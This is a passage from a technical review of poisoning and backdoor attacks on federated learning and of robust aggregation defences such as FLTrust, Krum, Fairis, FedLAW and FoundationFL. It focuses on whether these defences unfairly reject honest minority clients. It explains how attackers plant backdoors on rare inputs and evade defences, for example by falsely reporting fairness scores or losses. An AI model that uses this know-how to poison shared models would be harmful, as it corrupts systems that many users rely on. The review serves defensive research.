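Whether this protects minorities depends on the validation data. Suppose the test measures how much a small step along a group's average update reduces the loss. The table shows the reduction per unit of step size in the ten-client example.

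| Members of the group | Representative sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Four majority clients | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Three majority, one minority | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Two majority, two minority | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three majority, the attacker | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Every group reduces the loss, so checking only for harm would miss the attacker. The server must compare the groups. With a representative sample, a group with both minority clients reduces the loss less than a group with the attacker.

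Suppose the attacker belongs to groups A and B, one minority client to C and D, and the other to C and E. If the server fails every group that scores below 0.6, then A, B and C fail. A simple decoder clears anyone who belongs to at least one group that passed. It clears the minority clients because D and E passed. The attacker remains a suspect, but so do two innocent majority clients, one in A and C and the other in B and C. With a threshold of 0.7, all five groups fail and everyone is a suspect. FedGT uses a statistical decoder that allows for wrong test results, but a minority client that lowers the scores of both its groups produces the same pattern as a weak attacker.

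With a balanced sample, only the attacker's two groups do worse than the rest, and any threshold between 0.25 and 0.50 identifies only the attacker. The server therefore still needs trusted examples of the rare class, even when it groups clients. Larger groups would give clients more privacy but reduce each client's effect on the test. In a group of 20 with a balanced sample, the attacker would lower the result only from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference that noise in a small validation set could hide.

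## Can an attacker pass for an honest minority client?

Most of the attackers considered so far try to ruin the whole model or one of its classes. A more careful attacker changes the model's answers only on a few rare inputs. Honest clients who hold such inputs could correct the damage, but a strict server tends to reject these clients as unusual. A lenient server keeps them but also gives the attacker more freedom to alter the model.

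The attacker may not even need to look unusual. Suppose an attacker in the ten-client example trains on 80% ordinary data and 20% poisoned data, and sends the update (0.8, -0.2). The table compares its FLTrust score with that of an honest client that holds only the rare class.

| Trusted sample | Attacker | Honest minority client |
|---|---|---|
| Common class only | 0.97 | 0 |
| Same mix as the honest clients | 0.87 | 0.27 |
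| Equal numbers of both classes | 0.51 | 0.71 |

If the trusted sample has few or no rare examples, the server trusts the attacker more than the minority client. The adaptive attack by Cao and colleagues didn't test this because it was designed to raise the overall error.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) was the first large study of backdoors on rare inputs. The inputs were natural ones that a model would normally get right but that hardly occur in the training or test data, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. In two of the tasks, the attacker tried to make image classifiers label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The other tasks involved people in traditional costume, tweets about a film director and sentences about Athens. The simulated federations had between 200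 and 80,000 clients, and controlling 0.5% to 1% of them was enough to plant the backdoor.

The defences were Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, norm clipping (which shortens long updates) and adding a little noise to the model. On images, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped attackers who could only alter their data. Attackers who also controlled their own training got past all five defences. Krum strengthened some attacks because it discarded honest updates and kept the poisoned one.

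Wang and colleagues present their success rates only as curves. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from a common benchmark in which 10% of the clients were attackers. The table compares backdoors that use rare inputs with backdoors that use a fixed pattern the attacker adds to ordinary images. It shows the percentage of targeted inputs on which each backdoor worked, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack.

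| Rule | CIFAR-10, pattern | CIFAR-10, rare inputs | Handwriting, pattern | Handwriting, rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 46.6 | 65.2 | 91.6 |
| Median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 26.4 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 85.6 | 93.0 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 0.2 | 96.5 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 66.9 | 93.8 |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

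Krum almost eliminated the pattern on handwriting but did worse than plain averaging on rare inputs. Only Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the parts of the update it treats as malicious, did well in both columns for rare inputs. The backdoor still reached 100% on CIFAR-10 with it in at least one round. As with ByGARS, this reversal could also train the model away from an honest minority's data.

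### The honest clients rejected with the attacker

To see which clients the robust rules excluded, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum selected some of their updates, but only when several of the ten honest clients took part in the same round.

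In another test, they spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra images of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled. They measured fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected the honest client, so the model did badly on the WOW planes and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the model was fairer but had the backdoor. Adding noise weakened the backdoor too, but accuracy fell further for Southwest planes than for ordinary ones.

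Rejecting honest minority clients can harm the minority, and it can also help the attacker by removing the only updates that oppose the backdoor. The backdoor was weaker when honest clients held some of the rare images, probably because their training kept correcting it. It was still fairly strong when they held half of the images.

### Why testing the model seldom finds such a backdoor

Wang and colleagues prove that a small change to a network can be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $m$ rare inputs would make the network misclassify it. An attacker can then get the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights $W$ of one layer, where

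$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs to that layer. When there are fewer rare inputs, the change needed is smaller and harder to notice. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples, ordinary and rare combined, so it doesn't cover every network.

They also argue that a backdoor can occupy a region so small that a search guided by gradients would almost certainly miss it. Their proof sketch defines the region as all inputs whose features, each uniform between 0 and 1, average at least one half, but that includes half of all inputs. The argument works with a cut-off of three quarters, which leaves fewer than four inputs in a million when there are 100 features. A server with a correctly labelled example from the region can run the model on that example instead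 of searching.

### What trusted data have achieved against backdoors

*Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust on federated fine-tuning. FLTrust cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.87% to 1.76% when 30% of clients were malicious, and from 31.27% to 4.02% when half were. Accuracy on clean data stayed within 0.2 points of its level without an attack. But FLTrust only slowed the backdoor and did not remove it, and the attackers kept trust scores of 0.23 to 0.25 because 80% of each attacker's data were clean.

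Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, found a narrower benefit in detecting network intrusions. Their attackers wanted the model to classify malicious traffic as harmless when a few features were shifted by a chosen amount. The server had at least 1,024 trusted records that didn't overlap with the clients' data. They tested FLTrust and their own method, RepGuard, which compares the internal features, outputs and accuracy of clients' models on the trusted records with those of a model trained by the server.

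With a shift of 0.5, the backdoor worked on 40% of targeted inputs under plain averaging, 23% under FLTrust and 10% under RepGuard. With a shift of 2 or more, it worked on almost all targeted inputs under every rule. On one of the three datasets, FLTrust reduced the success of a strong backdoor from 99.9% to 58.6%, but on the other two, trusted data gave no protection against it.

In a separate test, the server knew the exact shift and could check how each client's model responded to it, which reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 12%. Tusar and Sazid conclude that knowing the trigger, rather than comparing internal features, suppresses the backdoor. For a backdoor on rare natural inputs, the equivalent of knowing the trigger would be having a trusted sample that contains those inputs with correct labels. Tusar and Sazid didn't test this case. Dao and colleagues left FLTrust out of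 their benchmark because they assumed the server had no clean data.

With ten clients and two assumed attackers, RepGuard keeps only the six clients with the highest scores, so it also rejects at least two honest clients every round. On the most uneven data, it held the backdoor to 48%, compared with 86% for FLTrust. The results don't show which honest clients it rejected.

### Attacks on fairness and the Fairis defence

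An attacker can also make the model treat one demographic group worse without reducing its overall accuracy. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which one malicious client increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. The defence proposed in *Fairis* weights each client by a fairness score instead of comparing its update with other clients' updates.

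The score $F_k$ is the absolute difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that client $k$'s model recognises. It is 0 if the shares are equal and 1 if the model recognises every positive case in one group and none in the other. The client's weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta-F_k}{\sum_j(\eta-F_j)}, \qquad \eta>1 .$$

The server needs no trusted data. Each client calculates the score itself and reports it to the server. To do this, the client needs correct outcomes and group membership for its own records, which must include positive cases from both groups.

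Trivedi and colleagues prove that raising a client's score lowers its weight, if the other scores stay fixed, but never to zero. If the server also caps the length of every update at $C$, client $k$ can move the model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round. These guarantees hold only if malicious clients report their scores honestly. In one example with $\eta=1.01$, clients with scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 get weights of 9%, 44% and 47%. If the first client falsely reported a score of zero, its weight would rise to 38%.

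The tests of Fairis used three clients, one of them malicious, and three financial datasets. The table shows the attacker's weight as the attacker puts more emphasis on increasing the disparity. An equal share would be 0.333. The numbers in brackets are the changes in the attacker's accuracy compared with an honest run. Other defences might detect a large change.

| Dataset | Strength 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
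|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.324 (0.040) | 0.224 (0.063) | 0.118 (0.070) | 0.005 (0.145) |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.268 (0.012) | 0.198 (0.005) | 0.152 (0.038) | 0.048 (0.111) |
| Adult Income | 0.343 (0.057) | 0.335 (0.183) | 0.336 (0.238) | 0.183 (0.201) |

On Taiwan Credit, Fairis reduced the weight of attackers whose accuracy was almost normal. On Adult Income, it gave the attacker more than an equal share in three of the four tests, because the honest clients' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked better than average.

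A lower weight for the attacker didn't always help the honest clients. At strength 2 on Taiwan Credit, the average disparity in their models was 0.409 with Fairis and 0.542 with equal weights. On Adult Income, it was 0.510 with Fairis and 0.479 with equal weights. For German Credit, the paper's text reports an improvement over plain averaging, but its table shows a slight deterioration.

### Could the fairness score penalise an honest minority client?

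A high score doesn't show that a client is malicious. Suppose nine banks have scores of 0.1, and a tenth mainly serves a minority group. Its model recognises 90% of positive cases in that group but only 50% among its few other customers, so its score is 0.4. With $\eta=1.01$, Fairis would give this bank, or an attacker with the same score, 6.9% of the weight instead of 10%. Yet the bank may hold the data that the shared model most needs.

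Small samples raise the score too. If a model recognises 80% of positive cases in both groups, a client with 100 such cases from each group will report an average score of about 0.05. With only five cases from one group and 100 from the other, the average is about 0.14. The score is an absolute value, so random differences in either direction look like unfairness. If a client has no positive cases from one group, the score is undefined.

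Trivedi and colleagues require positive weights because excluding a biased client may remove the data of the group that suffers the discrimination. They also acknowledge that a client with a weight of 0.005 contributes little in any round. Giving an honest minority client such a low weight is therefore still a false rejection.

A server with its own trusted sample could calculate the scores itself instead of relying on the clients' reports. If recognition rates were around 80% in both groups, it would need about 128 positive cases from each group to estimate the difference between the rates with a standard error of 0.05. Calculating the scores itself would let the server expose false reports, but not tell an attacker from an honest client with an unfair model.

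### The two errors as the threshold moves

A server that rejects clients whose suspicion scores exceed a threshold must trade off rejecting honest minority clients against accepting attackers. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 80 majority clients, 10 honest minority clients and 10 attackers, and their scores follow bell curves with means of 1, 3 and 4, respectively. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the majority and 1 for the other two groups.

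| Reject above | Minority clients rejected | Attackers accepted | All honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 84% | 0.3% |

With a threshold of 4, the server rejects 2% of all honest clients but 16% of the minority. With a threshold of 3.5, it rejects 31% of minority clients and accepts 31% of attackers. If trusted examples of the minority's data lowered its mean score from 3 to 1, a threshold of 2.5 would reduce both errors to 7%. But if the attackers' scores had the same distribution as the minority's, the server would accept the same share of both at any threshold. An attacker can achieve this by copying an honest client exactly, but it can then only distort the proportions of the data.

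Dao and colleagues measured these errors for several detectors on CIFAR-10. Against backdoors on rare inputs, FLAME detected only 7.0% of malicious updates. Indicator, which uses auxiliary data from outside the task, detected 99.2%, but only 13.6% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting every client in those rounds would have raised that share to about 15%, so Indicator hardly distinguished attackers from honest clients. A version of Multi-Krum that was given the number of attackers in each round detected 83.5% of malicious updates, and 83.5% of the updates it rejected were malicious, yet the backdoor still worked on 35.4% of its targets.

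### Capping influence and watching for longer

A server can limit every client's influence instead of rejecting anyone. If it caps the length of each update at $C$ (norm clipping) and averages $n$ updates, $f$ attackers can contribute at most $fC/n$ per round. This works well against attackers that try to take over the model in a single round. When attackers in Dao and colleagues' benchmark tried this by sending greatly enlarged updates, norm clipping cut the success rate of a pattern backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero.

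The cap did nothing against the longer attack on rare inputs, as the earlier table shows, because small contributions add up over hundreds of rounds. But it keeps the direction of an honest minority client's update, so that client can still oppose the backdoor. In the Fairis experiments, clipping shortened between 9% and 31% of honest clients' updates, depending on the configuration.

The server can also average each client's suspicion score over several rounds. In the illustrative example, averaging nine independent scores would reduce both error rates from 31% to 7%. But averaging reduces only random variation. If an honest minority client looks more suspicious than an attacker in every round, averaging over more rounds adds evidence for the wrong decision.

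The evidence for this approach is weak so far. When Tusar and Sazid added a memory of earlier trust scores to RepGuard, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49% to 39%, but the standard deviation across their six runs was at least 25 percentage points. They also rebuilt another defence that tracks suspicion over time, and it did no better than plain averaging. They suspect their version excluded honest clients with skewed data.

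A long record also takes time to build. In the handwriting task in *Attack of the Tails*, the server chose 30 of 3,383 clients per round, so a typical client would take part nine times in about 1,000 rounds. In a federation of a few hospitals that all take part in every round, this would take only nine rounds.

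## Can minority clients be protected without trusted data?

A server without trusted data can still reduce the harm to honest minority clients. It can mix updates before combining them, use a better robust rule, add updates of its own, ask clients for statistics about their data, or let each client keep a personal model. The lower bounds for rules that use only updates apply to the first three, so none of those can protect the minority in every case.

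### Mixing updates before aggregation

Karimireddy and colleagues first showed how badly robust rules perform on rare classes when nobody attacks. They trained a digit recogniser with 20 honest clients, on data in which each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the one before. When clients held different digits, accuracy was 98.8% with plain averaging, 89.9% with Krum, 82.6% with the geometric median and 80.4% with the median. The models trained with these robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. The test data must have been just as uneven, since such a model would score at most 30% on a balanced test. Centered clipping, which also did little harm in the hospital study, matched plain averaging.

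Their remedy is bucketing. The server randomly groups the updates into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance of the rule's inputs by $s$, but it can also multiply the share of bad inputs by up to $s$.

Bucketing works well when clients form two groups of similar size. If half of the clients send 1 and half send -1, the mean is 0 but the median is 1 or -1. After random pairing, about half of the pairs average to 0, so the median is also 0. Bucketing helps a small minority less. In the ten-client example, pairing never gives the two minority clients any influence on the second parameter.

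For the median with one attacker in ten, the recommended bucket size is four, according to the theory of Karimireddy and colleagues. Ten clients are then split into buckets of four, four and two. With these buckets, the second parameter moves in 27% of rounds, always in the right direction.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. With $f=1$, a minority client's mixture contains both minority clients and all seven majority clients, which gives the honest mean. A majority client's mixture contains the seven majority clients and two of the remaining three, which are all equally far away, so the result depends on how the server breaks the tie. An attacker can ensure that its update is included by sending (0.1, -1), which is slightly closer to the majority than the minority's updates are.

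| Method | Average move | Distance from the honest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Median alone | (1, 0) | 0.31 |
| Median of buckets of two | (0.67, 0) | 0.25 |
| Median of buckets of four | (0.72, 0.07) | 0.17 |
| Median after neighbour mixing, tie favours the minority | (0.78, 0.22) | 0 |
| Median after neighbour mixing, attacker sends (0.1, -1) | (0.79, 0) | 0.22 |
| Plain averaging | (0.70, 0.10) | 0.14 |

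Neighbour mixing also helps the minority when there is no attacker. If the nine honest clients train alone and the server still allows for one attacker, the model moves by (0.875, 0.125), so the minority keeps more than half of the influence it should have, while the median alone would give it none. If the server allows for three attackers among ten clients, each majority client mixes only with other majority clients, and the minority loses its influence again.

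*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested bucketing and neighbour mixing on handwritten digits with 20 clients. Half of the training data were spread evenly and half were sorted by digit. The attackers used a greatly enlarged form of inner product manipulation. Robust rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six. With neighbour mixing, the rules stayed accurate with nine attackers.

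With 30% attackers, neighbour mixing no longer protected the rules once more than 80% of the data was sorted by digit. Wang and colleagues explain that honest updates are then so far apart that attackers are more likely to be among a client's nearest neighbours. The attacker at (0.1, -1) succeeds in the same way. In theory, mixing is guaranteed to improve a rule only if the share of attackers is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ measures the rule's worst-case error. This limit is always below one ninth, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments with 30% attackers.

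### Cutting off distant updates

Centered clipping shortens distant updates but keeps their direction, so an attacker still pulls the result slightly towards itself in every round. Wang and colleagues prove that this bias grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest clients. Their rule uses a truncated quadratic loss instead:

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } |x|\le\tau,\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } |x|>\tau. \end{cases}$$

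The server looks for the point $v$ that minimises $\sum_i \phi(\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert)$. An update further than $\tau$ from $v$ adds the same constant to the sum no matter how much further away it is, so it has no influence on the result.

Clipping gives distant clients, honest or not, some influence, while truncation gives them none. The model moves by (0.89, 0.04) if the server clips the ten updates to a distance of 0.5 from (1, 0), and by (1, 0) if the server truncates at the same distance.

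The ideal $\tau$ depends on the honest mean and on how far honest updates spread around it. The server has neither value, so it estimates them from the median and the median absolute deviation (the middle value of the distances from the median). In the ten-client example, seven updates are identical, so the estimated spread is zero. The rule then excludes both minority clients, whether it starts from the median or the plain average. With the ideal $\tau$, it would accept every client, including the attacker, and move the model by (0.7, 0.1). Real majority updates would not be identical, but a small group would still have little effect on an estimate based on the middle client.

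Wang and colleagues show that the error has the best possible order, which doesn't mean that the rule protects a minority. For a share $\delta$ of attackers below one half, they prove

$$\lVert v-\bar\Delta\rVert^2 \le \frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}}\;V ,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the honest mean and $V$ is the average squared distance of honest updates from it. With one attacker in ten, the factor is 1, and $V$ is 0.35 in the running example. Ignoring the two minority clients completely causes a squared error of only 0.10, well within the bound.

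The rule did very well against strong attacks. With six attackers among 20 clients and 70% of the digit data sorted, its lowest accuracy across six attacks was 92.1%, while every other rule fell to about 10% under at least one attack. On CIFAR-10 with four attackers among 25 clients, its lowest accuracy was 68.2% and the next best was 53.3%, from the geometric median. (These CIFAR-10 minimums come from the individual results, because the paper's worst-case column overlooks some of them.)

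Clipping was sometimes better against attackers that stayed close to honest clients. Wang and colleagues show that the Huber rule is equivalent to centered clipping. In the same digit test, when attackers copied an honest client, the Huber rule reached 95.7% and truncation reached 92.6%. Truncation may have done worse because it discards honest updates. The results don't include recall for each digit, which would help to settle this.

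### Learning the clients' weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let the server learn how much weight each client deserves. Their method, FedLAW, looks for weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\ell_i\Big(w+\eta\sum_j\omega_j\Delta_j\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s own data. The weights add up to one, none exceeds a cap, and only a fixed number may be above zero. AutoBANT solves a similar problem with the loss on a trusted sample. FedLAW has to rely on losses that clients report, so each round needs a second exchange of messages, in which clients test a trial model.

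Parsa and colleagues argue that ordinary robust rules can neglect some labels because they give equal weight to every client that remains after filtering. But FedLAW's objective favours clients whose reported loss is low, so any freedom in the weights tends to benefit clients that the model already serves well, whereas fair methods favour those it serves poorly.

A client's chance of staying depends on its previous weight, its loss, and the inner product of its update with the current aggregate. In the ten-client example, the inner product is 0.7 for a majority client, 0.1 for a minority client, and -0.1 for the attacker. If all clients have equal losses and previous weights and the server excludes one client, it excludes the attacker and recovers the honest mean.

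Later in training, a minority client will probably have a higher loss than a majority client, because the model learns the common class first. The attacker can then take a minority client's place by reporting a loss that is lower than that client's by more than $0.2\eta$. Parsa and colleagues suggest filtering out suspiciously low losses, but the attacker can avoid the filter by reporting the same loss as a majority client. The server would then exclude a minority client instead of the attacker, and the model would move by (0.78, 0).

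They also argue that an attacker with too much weight can be detected in the next round, because its update conflicts with the aggregate. But here the new aggregate is at right angles to both the minority's updates and the attacker's, so neither conflicts with it and the inner products no longer separate them.

In the experiments, 200 clients trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and up to 40% were attackers. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, when 40% of clients flipped their labels, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and the best competing method reached 62.2%. When the data was more uneven and the attackers reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best competing method reached 56.2%. The experimenters divided the clients into ten equal groups, one for each class, so no class was rare and the main results don't test the claim about neglected labels.

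### Adding synthetic updates

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, keep the trimmed mean and the median but change what goes into them. In their method, FoundationFL, the server first records the largest and the smallest value of every parameter, which gives two extreme vectors $\Delta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$. It scores each client by its distance from the nearer one:

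$$s_i=\min\big(\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_{\min}\rVert\big).$$

The server then adds copies of the highest-scoring update, one for every two clients, and applies the ordinary rule to the enlarged set. The copies make the set more uniform, which limits what attackers can do.

In the ten-client example, the extremes are (1, 1) and (0, -1). The attacker scores 0, but the majority and minority clients all score 1, so small differences between real updates would determine which one the server copies.

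| Update copied five times | Trimmed mean, one attacker assumed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.75, 0.125) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0), from a majority client | (0.85, 0.08) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), from a minority client | (0.46, 0.46) | (0, 0) |

Copying a majority client's update further reduces the minority's influence. Copying a minority client's update exaggerates the rare class under the trimmed mean and stops the model from updating under the median.

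The experiments were more encouraging. When 20% of clients were attackers, FoundationFL's error on handwritten digits stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 under all seven main attacks, compared with 0.05 for plain averaging without an attack. With 45% attackers, the error was at most 0.12. When each client held only four digits, FoundationFL with the trimmed mean had an error of 0.09 under the Trim attack, compared with 0.42 for the trimmed mean alone.

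One result suggests that FoundationFL may also reduce false rejection. On shopping data with 100 categories of unequal size, the error without an attack was 0.17 for plain averaging, 0.21 for the trimmed mean and 0.23 for the median. With FoundationFL, it was 0.17 or 0.18. These are overall error rates, so they don't show whether accuracy improved on the rare categories. Fang and colleagues say that bias was not their focus and suggest combining the method with fairness techniques.

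FoundationFL's convergence proof applies to a method with trusted data, not to the method tested. The proof assumes that the server computes the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data, but FoundationFL copies a client's update because it has no such dataset.

### When plain averaging does better

*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain averaging can beat robust aggregation rules if attackers poison only their labels and clients' data differ enough.

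An attacker that falsifies labels but trains normally usually can't send an update of arbitrary length. It can shift the average by at most its share of the clients times the distance between its update and the honest mean. A robust rule may reduce this shift, but it also adds error by discarding honest clients, and this error grows as their data diverge. In the ten-client example, plain averaging is closer to the honest mean than the median is when one or two attackers send (0, -1), but the median is closer when three do.

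The experiments by Fang and colleagues include this comparison, with 20% of clients flipping labels:

| Data | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four per client | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Fashion images | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Shopping data | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Activity from smartphones | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Plain averaging had the lowest error, or tied for it, on the three image tasks but not on the other two, so it isn't a general defense even against label poisoning. It offers no protection if attackers can tamper with their updates directly. A server could rely on this result only if it could force clients to train normally, for example with trusted hardware.

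### Asking clients about their data

In *FedPCA*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to separate clients with rare data from clients with wrong labels. Both kinds of client have a high loss, so methods that judge clients by loss alone treat them alike. On RSNA ICH, a dataset of brain scans, they found that a fair method increased the weight of mislabelled clients, and that adding a robust method reduced the weight of those with rare data.

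FedPCA adds a second measurement, which doesn't use labels. Each client sorts its examples into clusters, using the features that the shared model computes, and calculates

$$S=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{C} n_j\lVert\mu_j-\bar\mu\rVert^2}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $n_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the size and centre of cluster $j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the features. A high score means that the model separates the examples well, so its loss should be low. If the loss is high anyway, the labels are probably wrong. If the loss is high and the score is low, the data are probably rare.

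In FedPCA, the server fits three groups to the clients' losses and scores. If a group's loss is unexpectedly high for its score, the server treats its data as mislabelled, and those clients either drop their data or keep only the examples that the model classifies confidently. Among the remaining clients, the server gives more weight to those with lower scores. This weighting helps clients with rare data, unlike most defences.

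The grouping may reject honest clients even when nobody has wrong labels. The server treats a group as mislabelled if its centre lies above the line through the other two centres. With correct labels, the three centres should lie along a downward slope, since loss falls as the score rises, but at least one will still lie above the line through the other two unless all three are exactly in line. The score is also undefined for a client whose examples all fall into one cluster, as could happen with a single class, because the sum is then zero and has no logarithm.

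A lying client is a more serious problem because each client calculates its own loss and score. Wu and colleagues designed the method to handle wrong labels, not false reports. An attacker can report a high loss and a low score, pass as a client with rare data, and receive extra weight. Attackers also gain by lying about themselves in Fairis and FedLAW, but there they try to look ordinary or fair.

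*Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning on Non-i.i.d. Data* (Singh et al., 2023) also aims to detect poisoning without excluding minority groups. Suppose a server asked clients to declare a group and compared each one only with others in the same group. In the ten-client example, the two honest minority clients would outvote one attacker that declared itself a minority client, but three such attackers would outvote them. The honest members of each group would have to outnumber the attackers in it, much as BOBA requires for each class.

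### A personal model for each client

Ditto, which Wu and colleagues describe as an early attempt to combine robustness with fairness, gives each client its own model. Client $i$ looks for a personal model $v_i$ that minimises

$$\ell_i(v_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_i-w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $w$ is the shared model. With $\lambda=0$, the client trains alone. A larger $\lambda$ keeps its model closer to the shared one.

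A personal model reduces the harm from a false rejection. Suppose a minority client's loss is bowl-shaped, with curvature 1 and a minimum at (0, 1), and the shared model, trained without that client, is at (1, 0). With $\lambda=1$, the client's personal model is at (0.5, 0.5), so it learns something about both classes. If an attacker damages the shared model, only half of the damage reaches the personal model.

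A personal model benefits only the client that holds the rare data. A clinic that sees a rare disease can recognise it, but if the shared model never learned the disease, it won't help a patient who has it at another hospital. A clinic with few records also has little data to train a personal model on.

### Comparison with trusted-data methods

The table compares these methods with three that use trusted data. Unless otherwise noted, it lists the share of attackers that each method withstood in experiments.

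| Method | Attackers tolerated | Effect on minority clients | Information required | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | 20% | Some influence with large buckets | Estimated share of attackers | Bucket sums are enough |
| Neighbour mixing | 45%, fewer with strong skew | Better if attackers are further from the majority | Limit on attackers | Server sees each update |
| Truncated quadratic | Under half, in theory | May exclude distant clients | Limit on attackers | Server sees each update |
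| FedLAW | 40% | May exclude clients with high losses | Reported losses, number to exclude | Server sees updates and losses |
| FoundationFL | 45% | Depends on the update it copies | Limit on attackers, for the trimmed mean | Server sees each update |
| Plain averaging | A few, if they only poison labels | Excludes nobody | None | Works with secure aggregation |
| FedPCA | Wrong labels, not false reports | Extra weight for rare data | Reported loss and score | Clients reveal two statistics |
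| Ditto | Depends on the shared model's rule | Useful personal model | Client's own data | Personal model can stay private |
| FLTrust | 40% to over 60%, adaptive attack | Underweights small groups | About 100 trusted records | Server sees each update |
| BOBA | Fewer than each class's honest holders, in theory | Nearly fair share for known classes | Trusted examples of each class | Server can infer class shares |
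| DiverseFL | No fixed limit if samples are genuine | Keeps unusual clients | Genuine sample from each client | Samples go to an enclave |

The main advantage of doing without trusted data is that nobody has to collect and label a sample. Clients don't necessarily get more privacy, because most of these servers still have to inspect each update and so can't use secure aggregation. Plain averaging and bucketing are exceptions, since the server needs only sums.

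Few experiments directly compare the two approaches. The experiments on BOBA compared it with bucketing combined with Multi-Krum, and BOBA had higher worst-case accuracy on all three datasets. The main experiments on FedLAW, FoundationFL and truncated quadratic aggregation compare them only with methods that don't use trusted data.

FoundationFL and FLTrust can be compared indirectly, because both papers tested 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, on digits divided in much the same way. Under the Trim attack, the error was 0.05 for FoundationFL and 0.06 for FLTrust. But both figures are averages over ten digits that were about equally common, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better for a hospital with a rare disease.
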